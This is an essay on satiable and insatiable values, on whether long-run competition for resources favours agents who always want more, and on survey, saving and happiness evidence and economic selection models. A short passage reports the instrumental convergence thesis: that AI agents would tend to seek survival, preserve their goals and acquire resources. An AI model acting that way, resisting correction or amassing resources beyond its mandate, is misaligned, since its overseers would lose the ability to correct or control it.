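# Satiable and insatiable values in long-run competition for resources

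## What satiable and insatiable values are

A value is satiable if a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy it, so that more adds little or nothing. With an insatiable value, more resources always matter, however much is already devoted to it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers use the distinction when they ask how people, institutions or machines with different values would fare if they competed for the same resources over a very long time. They worry that those who always want more will end up with nearly everything.

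Suppose two agents (anything that has aims and acts on them) each control a galaxy, and each then receives a second one. One agent wants a good life for a community of ten thousand people. Its first galaxy already provided far more than it needs for that, so it is indifferent to the second. The other agent wants as many happy people as possible to exist. The second galaxy lets it support twice as many, which makes it twice as well off by its own standard.

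A utility function represents such standards by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the usual rule is to multiply each possible outcome's number by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected value. The marginal value of a resource is the value that one more unit adds.

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Discounting is independent of satiability, though the two are easily confused. For example, someone who wants one village to flourish forever needs only a modest amount of resources each year, but needs it every year. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how different values might divide up the cosmos, treats the wish to preserve one's descendants and sacred sites as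 a value that extends to the far future but doesn't grow with the supply of resources.

### Three value curves

Let x be the amount of resources that an agent holds and v the value it gets from using them. Three simple curves cover most of what follows:

- Linear: v = x. Twice the resources give twice the value.
- Levelling off without ever stopping: v = 1 − exp(−x/k). The value approaches 1 and never quite gets there. The constant k sets how quickly it approaches.
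- A hard stop: v = min(x/s, 1). The value rises in a straight line until x reaches s, and after that it does not rise at all.

The table takes k = 10 and s = 50, and counts a galaxy as 100 units.

| Resources x | Linear | Levelling off (k = 10) | Hard stop (s = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.632 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.865 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 100 (one galaxy) | 100 | 0.99995 | 1 |
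| 200 (two galaxies) | 200 | 0.999999998 | 1 |

Each agent's scale is arbitrary, so only the shape of each column is meaningful. The 200 in the linear column does not mean that agent is two hundred times happier than the agent in the neighbouring column.

The saturation point is the amount beyond which a satiable value gains almost nothing. For the hard stop, it is s. The levelling curve has no natural cut-off, so its saturation point depends on the standard chosen. The curve reaches 99% of its maximum at about 46 units and 99.9% at about 69.

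An agent with the levelling curve will always accept free resources, just as a linear agent will, because the curve never stops rising. Both agents prefer the larger of any two guaranteed amounts. Their choices differ only when getting more resources means giving up something else the agent wants, or when there is risk.

Suppose an agent holds 100 units and can bet them all on a fair coin toss, either doubling them or losing everything. On the linear curve, keeping the 100 units is worth 100, and so is an even chance of 200, so the agent is indifferent. If the prize were 201 units, it would accept the bet. On either satiable curve, refusing is worth about 1 and accepting about 0.5, so the agent refuses. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a human version of this with power in place of wealth. They suggest that most people would much rather be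 sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. A linear agent would be indifferent between the two.

Satiable and insatiable agents can behave alike when they have few resources. A hard-stop agent values 20 units at 0.4, and it also values an even chance of 40 units or nothing at 0.4. Below its saturation point, it gambles just as a linear agent does, as long as the prize would not take it past that point. An agent's behavior when it has little is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with a galaxy's resources.

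Both shapes have awkward results. On the levelling curve, an agent with 50 units would refuse any prize, no matter how large, if it came with a 1% risk of losing everything. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call views of this general type "timid" and argue that they tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. They also find problems with "reckless" views, on which a big enough prize can justify almost any odds. With unbounded payoffs, these views face problems like the St Petersburg gamble, a coin game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay a fortune to play.

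### Raz, Nielsen and Bostrom

The terms come from moral philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called a principle satiable if "the demands the principles impose can be perfectly met". Huseby (2017) quotes and examines this definition in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*. Once people have fully met the demands of a satiable principle, nothing could satisfy it further. Raz held that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable. He thought the principle that one should make people happy is satiable, but the principle that one should maximise pleasure is not, and he criticised the utilitarian tradition for treating the first as if it were the second.

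Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, doubts that this view is consistent with Raz's later work. In that work, Raz considers a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two, and argues that the lifeguard has reason to save all five and so should come as close to that as possible. Edward replies that if reason can demand the impossible, nothing rules out fundamental moral principles that are insatiable. The objection seems to depend on what "can be met" means. The demand to save all five has an upper limit, even though this lifeguard cannot reach it. Likewise, a satiable value has a saturation point even if its holder never reaches it.

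Huseby distinguishes two kinds of satiability that Raz's definition does not clearly separate. A principle may be satiable because it requires only enough of something, even if a person could always have more. Or the value itself may be satiable, so that a person can have all of it that there is to have. Autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life, is a mixed case. Freedom from coercion can be complete, but a person can always have more options, and Huseby allows only that at some high level further options make no practical difference. He also warns against confusing a good with the resources that supply it. If extra vitamin D gave a perfectly nourished person a nice tan, that person would be no better nourished. Similarly, a rich holder of a satiable value may keep buying resources for uses unrelated to that value.

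Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, applied the idea of satiable values to distributive justice. Sufficientarians believe that justice is about everyone having enough, and their critics ask why any particular level should count as enough. Nielsen sets the level at the point where the values that matter to justice are completely fulfilled. Cato and Chung (2023) report in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?* that his examples include autonomy, capability (what a person is able to do and be) and reasonable contentment. He accuses the critics of a "numbers fallacy" because they represent welfare levels as ordinary numbers, to which one can always add another unit, and so assume without argument that the value is insatiable.

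Cato and Chung object to theories on which moral value jumps at a threshold. They prove, for a broad class of cases, that such theories treat two nearly identical situations very differently. This is a fair objection to a value that a person either has or lacks, whose curve is a single step from 0 to 1. It does not apply to the hard-stop curve, which bends at the saturation point without jumping. Satiability therefore does not require an abrupt threshold.

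In writing about AI, "satiable" came to describe demands for resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems whose demands could be satiated with few resources as a way to reduce the risk of conflict with them. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, applied the idea to people as well, suggesting that some parts of human values are "highly resource-satiable". Aggregative moral views, which judge outcomes by adding up the good in them, are not, because one more happy mind adds as much good when there are already ten billion as when there are ten.

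A single agent can have values of both kinds, and Bostrom gives a formula for one way of combining them. Leaving out a small correction term and the case of negative values, it is U = U₁(1 + γU₂). U₁ can grow without limit (the number of paperclips, say), U₂ runs only from 0 to 1, and γ sets how much U₂ matters. Because the bounded part multiplies the unbounded one, it still matters as the agent grows rich. With γ = 0.1, an increase of one percentage point in U₂ raises the total by about 0.1%, so an agent with a hundred billion galaxies would give up about a hundred million of them for that increase. (Bostrom's figure is a billion, which looks like a slip by a factor of ten.) Even a millionth of a hundred million galaxies is a hundred galaxies, far more than is needed for a value that a fraction of one galaxy would satisfy.

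### Wanting to consume and wanting to acquire

The curves describe how much an agent values resources it uses for its own ends. They don't determine how much it will try to get, because an agent may also gather resources as a means to something else. This is called instrumental accumulation, and a satiable agent can have strong reasons to do it.

Consider an agent with the levelling curve that has 50 units and faces a 10% chance that a rival will take them all. Its expected value is about 0.894. If it acquired another thousand units and spent them on walls and guards that cut the risk to 1%, its expected value would rise to about 0.983. If it consumed the thousand units instead, leaving the risk unchanged, it would gain less than 0.007. An agent that has almost no use for more resources may therefore have a strong reason to collect twenty times what it has. This is defensive accumulation,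 gathering resources to protect what one already has from rivals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for a general version of this called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want many of the same means. According to *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical examination of the thesis, he and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expect an agent to want to survive, keep its desires as they are, improve itself and acquire resources, even without knowing anything about its basic desires. If they are right, satiable values offer less protection against greed than the curves suggest.

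An insatiable agent that heavily discounts the future may turn everything it has into happy lives or paperclips this year and have nothing left to invest.

### The selection worry

The fear that satiable values will lose out in the long run can be set out as an argument:

1. Agents with insatiable values acquire more resources than agents with satiable values, who slow down or stop near their saturation points.
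2. Resources help their holder to acquire further resources, so a lead compounds.
3. The competition lasts a long time, and nothing in it (a law, a treaty, a catastrophe, a change of values) wipes out the lead.
4. So agents with insatiable values come to hold nearly everything.

*Stratified Utopia* draws on a related argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who expects competition to favour whoever can plan over longer and longer periods. The essay suggests that satiable values might disappear if this competition runs for long enough before anyone divides up the cosmos. But the competition Hanson describes favours patience, while premise 1 requires both patience and a linear curve. A patient holder of a satiable value could survive this competition when an impatient paperclip maker would not. Patience can also change. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who expected to live for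 an extremely long time might care much more about distant rewards, since they might be around to enjoy them.

Risk complicates premise 1 further. A linear agent that accepts the double-or-nothing bet ten times in a row has one chance in 1,024 of surviving, and if it survives it has 1,024 times what it started with. Most such agents would be ruined, so the typical insatiable agent would do far worse than a cautious satiable one. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the typical agent, because one lucky agent among thousands could be enough, provided that it then stops betting everything. Bostrom and colleagues note that even the largest holder, with perfectly diversified assets, could lose its place to an upstart that gets extremely lucky.

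Economic models of growth and saving can describe more exactly how fast a lead compounds. Premise 1 also assumes that many human wants level off. *Stratified Utopia* offers introspection as evidence, reporting that the part of its writer that enjoys weekend parties doesn't care whether the universe is ten times larger. The essay concedes that people may think differently about distant galaxies in the abstract than they would if someone offered them one. Surveys that ask people how much they would want give another kind of evidence.

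### Three meanings of losing

Suppose the argument succeeds. It still establishes only something about shares, and "losing" can also mean two worse things.

A community with the hard-stop curve and a saturation point of 50 units can lose most of its share of the world's resources without losing any value. If it holds 60 of the world's 100 units, and the total grows to 6,000 while it keeps its 60, its share falls from 60% to 1% but its value stays at 1. Bostrom and colleagues describe an economy so large that 5% of output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other goods. They estimate that this would require world output to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. People who owned only that 5% would have lost most of the economy, but each would receive well over three times the world's 2017 output per head, which was $11,000.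 A smaller share would still be a loss for anyone whose value is comparative, such as a person who wants to be the richest.

A holding can also fall below the saturation point. If the community drops from 60 units to 20, its value drops to 0.4, even if the whole world shrinks to 25 units at the same time and the community's share rises to 80%. *Stratified Utopia* raises the possibility that fast-expanding alien civilisations could leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that this could be too few to saturate ordinary human values. It is hard to believe that a value such as weekend parties would need that many. A value that did need more than 100,000 galaxies would still be satiable by definition, but until it had them it would compete for resources much as an insatiable one does.

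The community might instead lose control of what it holds. Its 60 units would still support it, but someone else would decide whether that continues. *Stratified Utopia* mentions that such an arrangement could break down because attack may prove easier than defence, or because agreements made today may not bind anyone in the far future. The community's value is still 1 this year. But if there is a 2% chance each year that whoever controls the units will take them all, the community has only about a 13% chance of still having them after a century.

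A falling share doesn't have to cause either of these other losses. But it can make them more likely, because a rival with a hundred times the community's resources may be able to seize the community's 60 units whenever it finds a use for them.

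## A lottery question in 33 countries

Many economics textbooks start from the claim that human wants are unlimited. If that were literally true, hardly anyone would have satiable wants about wealth, and insatiable competitors would have little to displace. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, complains that the textbooks either offer no evidence for the claim or rely on anecdotes, such as the car buyer who soon wants a better car. He and Renata Bongiorno, both psychologists at British universities, tested the claim in a 2022 study in *Nature Sustainability*.

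Bain and Bongiorno asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their ideal life and how much money they would have in it. Participants then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold each time to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain explains in ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life* that they chose a lottery because large sums might otherwise have made people think of long working hours, risky investments or crime. Every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so they predicted that anyone with unlimited wants would pick the largest prize.

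Fewer than 25% of people chose the $100 billion prize. In most countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports similar results in the study's two samples, one of about 2,000 people and a later one of nearly 6,000. Few people chose the smallest prizes, many chose $1 million or $10 million, very few chose $1 billion, and more chose $100 billion. The people who chose $100 billion seem to have wanted as much as they could get, because if they had only had higher targets than everyone else, more of them would probably have chosen $1 billion.

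The share choosing the top prize varied widely between countries. In the first sample it was 32% in the United States and 8% in China, and in the second it ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. The share was similar in richer and poorer countries, but tended to be higher where people put the group before the individual and where they more readily accept inequality. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that few people in China had unlimited wants, even though the country has both features. Younger people and city dwellers chose the top prize more often, while gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference.

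People who chose the $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use it to address social problems. This matters because moral wants may have no limit even where personal ones do. But most of them said they would spend it on themselves, and they ranked other people's welfare no higher among their values than the other respondents did.

### What choosing a prize reveals

Turning down the $100 billion is an odd choice. Even an agent with the levelling-off curve would choose the largest prize, and one with a hard stop would be indifferent between any two prizes above its saturation point. Only someone who expects the extra billions to make life worse has a reason to prefer $10 million.

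Some people may well expect that, since great wealth can bring publicity, envious relatives and guilt. But many probably answered a slightly different question, how much would be enough, because the researchers had just asked them how much money they wanted in their ideal life. Either way, a limited answer is some evidence of a saturation point. Choosing the top prize is weaker evidence of an insatiable want, because a person who would be content with $10 million might take $100 billion simply because it was on offer, as might a person whose saturation point was $20 billion. The share who chose it may therefore overstate how many people want money without limit.

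Other problems bias the answers in the opposite direction. Nobody had to give anything up for the prize, and very few people know from experience what they would want once they had $10 million.

Money at today's prices is also a poor guide to how people would value a large share of all resources. At a 4% return, $10 million provides $400,000 a year, about 36 times the world's output per head in 2017. The majority's wants are limited, but the present world economy could not come close to meeting them for everyone. Until it could, people with these wants would have reason to compete for resources much as insatiable people do. Bostrom and colleagues considered it possible for the economy to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which could in principle meet these wants for the 2017 population.

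Suppose that one person in five has insatiable wants and gets $100 billion, while the other four get $10 million each. The four together have 0.04% of the money. If only one person in a hundred had insatiable wants, the other ninety-nine would still have only about 1%. The fraction of people with insatiable wants is therefore a poor measure of the fraction of resources that people want for insatiable ends.

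### Whether new wants replace old ones

Economists who responded to the study pointed Bain to work by Richard Easterlin, an economist known for his research on income and happiness. Easterlin used a large American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that listed ten goods, such as a second car, a holiday home and travel, and asked people which they had and which were part of their idea of a good life. He concluded that as people's incomes rose and they had more of these goods, they still wanted about two more than they had. If so, a person who chose $10 million in the lottery would want more after winning it.

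*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed the data using all 11,865 respondents, whereas Easterlin had used selected subsets. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who already owns all ten goods on the list has none left to report wanting. Comparing rich and poor people also doesn't show how a person's wants change as they get richer.

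Bain replies that he used the list because Easterlin had, and that the survey's broader questions avoid the problem. Only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. This is better evidence, since money can buy goods that are not on any list. But the proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. People's saturation points evidently depend partly on their society, so these points could keep rising over a long future even if most people have one at any given time.

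### Whether the rich save more

How people use money they already have is stronger evidence than what they say about a lottery. People with high incomes in a given year save a larger share of them, but the economist Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that this could be because some of them are having an unusually good year and saving much of the extra money for worse ones. People who are rich throughout their lives might save no larger a share than anyone else.

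Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, tested this with three American surveys. One deliberately included many rich households and recorded how their wealth changed over six years in the 1980s. The table gives median saving as a percentage of income for households whose heads were in their forties. The first column ranks households by average income. The second ranks them by income predicted from their earlier income, which removes much of the effect of a lucky year.

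| Income group | Ranked by average income | Ranked by predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1% | 2% |
| Second fifth | 9% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 11% | 11% |
| Fourth fifth | 17% | 17% |
| Highest fifth | 24% | 25% |
| Top 5% | 37% | 40% |
| Top 1% | 51% | 46% |

The figures for the top 1% are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the difference between the top and the bottom is much larger. Dynan and colleagues also found this difference when they used education or spending on food as a guide to lasting income.

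Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, reached a similar conclusion with data from 2022. For households close to retirement, they divided wealth, including pension rights, by lifetime earnings. The ratio was about 0.25 for the bottom 60% of earners, 0.45 for those between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and 1.01 for the top 2%, so the difference is concentrated among the very highest earners.

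Other economists disagree. Fagereng and colleagues found in Norwegian records that the rich do not save a larger share of their income, and that their wealth grows faster only because their assets rise in price. When Llanes and colleagues removed such gains from their own figures, the ratio for the top 2% fell to 0.71, still about twice that of the ninth decile. They also note that the Norwegian study ranked families by wealth, which mixes people who are becoming rich with retired people who already are. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, finds that the usual method of ranking by wealth overstates how unequal saving rates are because it ignores people's movement between ranks. His criticism does not apply to rankings by lifetime earnings. Whether rich people save their salaries or hold on to shares that have doubled in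 price also makes little difference to who ends up with most of the resources.

Rich people can save a lot even if their wants are satiable. Someone who earns $2 million a year and has no use for more than $200,000 of it will save 90% unless they give the rest away or work less. Caution can also lead rich people to save a lot. Dynan and colleagues simulated poor and rich households that had identical preferences, faced uncertain incomes and medical bills, and were guaranteed a minimum standard of living. The poor households saved nothing, because the guarantee protected them, while the rich ones saved 17% of their income during their working lives.

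Such motives may not be enough to explain why the richest households save so much. Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that their behavior doesn't fit any model in which people save only to pay for later consumption, their own or their heirs'. He concludes that they either value wealth for itself or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or social status. A person who values wealth for itself may have no saturation point. But the person with $1.8 million left over each year accumulates just as fast, so we can't tell the two apart by their high saving rates.

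### Whether happiness levels off with income

If more money stopped making people happier at some income, that would be a reason to think their wants are satiable, regardless of what they say or how much they save. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, seemed to find such a point in more than 450,000 responses to a daily telephone survey of Americans. People's reports of how they had felt the day before improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year, but their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising.

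Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no levelling off in feelings either. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, and collected about 1.7 million reports. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement, whether from $40,000 to $80,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000.

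Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* (2023) reported that happiness levelled off at around $100,000, but only among the least happy fifth or so of people. For everyone else it kept rising with income. The earlier survey had missed this because its questions were better at detecting misery than at distinguishing degrees of happiness. Money therefore seems able to buy only a limited amount of relief from misery. In a 2024 paper, Killingsworth compared these respondents with separate samples of people worth millions of dollars, who were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people on high incomes. All of these findings are correlations, and being happier may also help people earn more.

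A logarithmic curve differs from the three curves introduced earlier. It has no upper limit, so it represents an insatiable value by the definition used here, but each equal gain in happiness takes twice as much money as the last. It also makes the lottery answers harder to understand. Wealth grows tenfold three times between $10,000 and $10 million, and four times between $10 million and $100 billion. If happiness followed the logarithm of wealth all the way up, the second range would add a third more happiness than the first, and people who stopped at $10 million would give up more than half of the available gain.

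The more likely explanation is that the curve flattens at levels of wealth that surveys of ordinary incomes never reach. On a logarithmic curve, moving from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth exactly as much as getting $200 million instead of $100 million. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how great abundance might reduce conflict, suggests that most people who now live on $100,000 would care far more about the first gain. That is a guess about how people would choose, but the lottery answers fit it.

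### Wanting to be first

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how to improve the long-term future, points out that one person's desire for status, meaning a desire to rank above other people, is satiable. Someone who wants to be richer than as many people as possible gains less from extra wealth as fewer people remain to overtake, and nothing after becoming the richest. But if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

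Suppose two neighbours each want $10 million. A total of $20 million satisfies both. If each instead wants to be richer than the other, no total can satisfy both. Whoever is behind tries to overtake, which puts the other behind, so both keep accumulating for as long as they can. Doubling the wealth of both would not help, because their ranks would stay the same.

Fewer than a quarter of the 8,000 people chose a prize that would have made them the richest in the world, but that is still up to 2,000 people, at most one of whom could have been the richest. It is unclear from the study how many wanted the rank and how many wanted the money, although the top prize was more popular in countries where people accept inequality, as one would expect if status mattered.

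*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that abundance can soften competition for status to some degree, since everyone can have a high standard of living even when wealth is very unequal. Abundance protects those who lose the competition from poverty, but it does not give people a reason to stop competing. The essay also concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes. Carroll uses the same two motives, status and power, to explain why the richest households save so much.

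### People and wealth

Judging by the lottery answers, at least three quarters of people seem to have satiable wants for money, with the share ranging from 61% to 92% across countries. How much of the world's wealth these people own is much less certain, because nobody has matched people's answers with what they own. If the 32% of Americans who chose the top prize are no richer than other Americans, they own about 32% of the country's wealth. Bain found that social class made little difference to the answers, which supports this assumption.

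But Llanes and colleagues report that the top 5% of American households held 61% of net worth in 2022. If Carroll's account is true of all these households, and 32% of the remaining wealth also belongs to people with insatiable wants, the total is about 73%. That is probably too high, since some of the very rich must simply earn more than they care to spend. Still, a minority with insatiable wants could already control most of the wealth, and their share will grow if they also save a larger part of their income than everyone else.

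## Two owners of capital in one growing economy

How quickly heavy savers pull ahead depends on what everyone else spends and on the return on capital. Suppose two owners, who could be people, families or institutions, each start with 100 units of capital that earn 5% a year, compounded continuously. The saver reinvests everything, while the spender spends a fixed amount each year and reinvests the rest. Both live forever, and the model leaves out theft and war.

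### What a fixed level of spending costs

Call the return r, the spender's yearly spending c and its wealth W, which starts at W₀ = 100. Wealth grows by the return and shrinks by the spending:

dW/dt = rW − c

A fund of c/r would earn exactly enough to pay for the spending. At 4 units a year, the fund would need 4/0.05 = 80 units. Let G be the spender's wealth beyond this fund, so that G = W − c/r. Then dG/dt = rW − c = rG, so G grows at the full rate r, just as the saver's wealth does. Adding the fund back gives

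W(t) = (W₀ − c/r)e^(rt) + c/r

The saver has W₀e^(rt). After a long time the fixed c/r is negligible beside the growing terms, and the spender's share of the total approaches

(W₀ − c/r) / (2W₀ − c/r)

| Spending a year | c/r | Share after 50 years | Share after 100 years | Limiting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 48.1% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 40 | 38.8% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 80 | 21.0% | 17.0% | 16.7% |
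| 5 | 100 | 7.6% | 0.7% | 0% |

If the spender spends 5 units a year, it uses all its income, so its wealth stays at 100 while the saver's grows. At 6 units a year, it runs out of money after about 36 years.

The quantity c/r is also the present value of the spending, the sum that would cover all of it if set aside today. Spending 4 units a year forever leaves an owner in the same position as giving away 80 units at the start and then reinvesting everything. The spender never falls behind the other owner by more than those 80 units would have grown to. Its share therefore stops falling, and if its spending is small compared with its wealth, it keeps nearly half of the total wealth forever.

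This depends on the spending staying fixed, or at least growing more slowly than capital. If spending starts at 0.4 and rises by 3% a year, its present value is 0.4/(0.05 − 0.03) = 20, and the limiting share is still 44.4%. But if an owner spends 1% of its wealth every year, its wealth grows at 4% instead of 5%. It spends only 1 unit in the first year, yet its share falls to 27% after a century and 0.7% after five centuries, and keeps falling towards zero. After about 160 years it has a smaller share than the owner who spends a fixed 4 units a year. People whose saturation points rise in step with their society's wealth will be in this position.

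### When the spender chooses how much to spend

Now suppose the second owner chooses its spending to get as much value as possible over time. In a year when it spends c, its utility is −exp(−αc). This is the levelling-off curve from earlier with 1 subtracted, which doesn't affect the owner's choices. A large α means the owner is easily satisfied. It discounts the future at a rate ρ, which is lower than r.

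On the best plan, the owner can't gain by moving a unit of spending from one date to another. A unit saved today grows to e^(rt) units by date t, but value at that date counts for only e^(−ρt) as much as value today. The marginal value of spending must therefore fall at a rate of r − ρ a year. Marginal value here is α exp(−αc), so spending has to rise by (r − ρ)/α each year:

c(t) = c₀ + (r − ρ)t/α

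The present value of all this spending must equal the owner's wealth, which fixes the starting level at c₀ = rW₀ − (r − ρ)/(αr). Wealth is then

W(t) = W₀ + (r − ρ)t/(αr)

The satiable owner's wealth rises linearly while the saver's rises exponentially, so the satiable owner's share of the total approaches zero. With ρ = 3% and α = 1, the satiable owner spends 4.6 units in the first year, which gives it 99% of the maximum satisfaction it could get. Its spending then rises by 0.02 units a year and its wealth by 0.4. After a century it has 140 units and is 99.9% satisfied, but the saver has about 14,800, and the satiable owner's share is below 1%. Greater patience would raise this share only slightly. If the satiable owner did not discount the future at all, it would have 200 units after a century, or 1.3% of the total.

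An owner with a hard stop at 4 units a year needs 80 units of capital to pay for everything it wants, which leaves a surplus of 20. It could reinvest the surplus forever and end up with 16.7% of the total, or give the surplus to the saver, in which case its wealth would stay at 80 and its share would go to zero. Both plans give it the full value of 1 every year, so its preferences do not favour either, and the model can predict only that its share will end up between 0% and 16.7%.

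These two owners get almost the same value every year, but their shares differ because the owner with the levelling-off curve always gains a little from spending more. It has no other use for its wealth, so it would waste any capital it never planned to spend. The present value of its spending therefore equals its entire fortune of 100 units, and nothing remains to compound. The other owner gains nothing from spending more than 4 units, so it has no reason to use up the surplus.

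Even a slight interest in something else would determine what an owner does with the surplus. For example, an owner who cared slightly about the number of happy lives in the distant future would reinvest the 20 units, because each would grow to 148 units after a century. The person in the previous section who earns $2 million a year and wants to spend only $200,000 faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Such people's share of future resources depends on what they do with the money they don't need.

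If the saver's value is linear in what it spends and it discounts at 3%, it gains about 2% in value by waiting a year to spend each unit. The same is true every year, so without a deadline it never spends anything. It comes to own nearly everything, but it gets no value from its wealth unless it eventually stops accumulating and spends. If it discounted at 6% instead, it would spend its whole fortune at once.

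### The most patient owner

So far capital has earned 5% however much of it there is. Economists usually assume that the return falls as capital accumulates, because an extra machine adds less to an economy that already has many. In 1928 the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient people in such an economy would end up with everything. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018) recount in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* that Truman Bewley later proved this conjecture. In the long run the most patient owner holds all the capital, and everyone else's consumption goes to zero.

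Suppose one owner discounts the future at 3% and another at 4%. While capital earns 3.5%, the more patient owner saves, because the return is higher than its discount rate. The extra capital pushes the return down to 3%, at which point the patient owner keeps its wealth steady. The other owner would need a return of at least 4% to do the same, so it runs down its wealth and then borrows against its future wages. Eventually all its wages go to paying its debts.

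Robert Becker changed one assumption in 1980 by ruling out debt. The most patient owner still ends up with all the capital, but the others keep their wages and live on them. That income may be enough if their wants are modest and labour still earns a good wage.

Both results assume that people live forever and know the future. The shape of each owner's value curve doesn't affect who ends up with the capital, because the economy settles at a constant level of consumption, where the marginal value of consumption is also constant. A satiable owner who discounts at 2.9% would therefore take all the capital from an insatiable one who discounts at 3%, provided that the satiable owner still gains something from extra consumption. Premise 1 of the selection worry would be false in that economy.

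A single discount rate can't always describe an owner's patience. Drugeon and Wigniolle study owners who give extra weight to the present over all later dates, which economists call present bias. An owner gives weight 1 to today, βδ to the next period, βδ² to the one after, and so on. A lower β means stronger bias. If the owners have logarithmic utility, the one with the lowest value of (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ) wins. This value is 0.070 for an owner with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.7, and 0.066 for one with δ = 0.94 and β = 0.9. The second owner wins because its present bias is weaker, even though it discounts more heavily between later periods.

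Drugeon and Wigniolle also consider an economy with a constant return on capital, like that of the saver and the spender. Each owner's consumption then grows at its own steady rate, and everyone else's becomes negligible relative to the fastest grower's, even if they are getting richer too. For some preferences, the return on capital affects which owner grows fastest, so a change in technology can change the winner even when no one's preferences change.

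Ramsey's result supports Robin Hanson's expectation that competition will favour long planning, because even a small difference in patience is eventually decisive if it lasts. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson gives the example of a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals, which will probably survive the year but is less likely to survive for decades.

Eveson and Thijssen (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Existence of Quasi-Equilibrium in Exchange Economies*, find a related problem among people who care about the indefinite future for its own sake. If total resources settle at a constant level, then in any equilibrium of the kind they study, at least one person gets nothing in the indefinite future unless people's relative weights on the far future and the indefinite future agree. This happens because people value time differently, and it can happen even if none of them wants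 more than the others.

### Survival in markets

Ramsey's owners face no uncertainty. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked who survives when people also disagree about what will happen. They proved that if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives.

Their result needs several other assumptions, which Blume and Easley (2008) set out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. A finite number of traders live forever and maximise expected discounted utility. Total resources stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Each trader always gains from more consumption, but gains less from each further unit, and the marginal value of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

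In the simplest case, where the same random process repeats every period, each trader has a survival index:

s = ln β − D

β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to this one. D measures the error in the trader's beliefs. If event i has true probability pᵢ and the trader thinks it is qᵢ, then D is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all events. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning its consumption goes to zero.

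Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trader who thinks it is fair has D = 0.020, so the mistake lowers its index by about as much as discounting the future by an extra 2% a period would. If that trader has a discount factor of 0.99, its index is −0.030. A trader who knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.96 has a lower index, −0.041, and vanishes, because the first trader's greater patience outweighs its mistake.

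In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) give a short proof that the shape of the value curve doesn't matter. When markets are complete, the ratio between two traders' marginal values changes at a rate equal to the difference between their indices, apart from random variation that averages out. Over time, the ratio of the loser's marginal value to the winner's grows without limit. The winner can't consume more than the fixed maximum, so its marginal value can't fall to zero. The loser's must therefore rise to infinity, which happens only as its consumption approaches zero.

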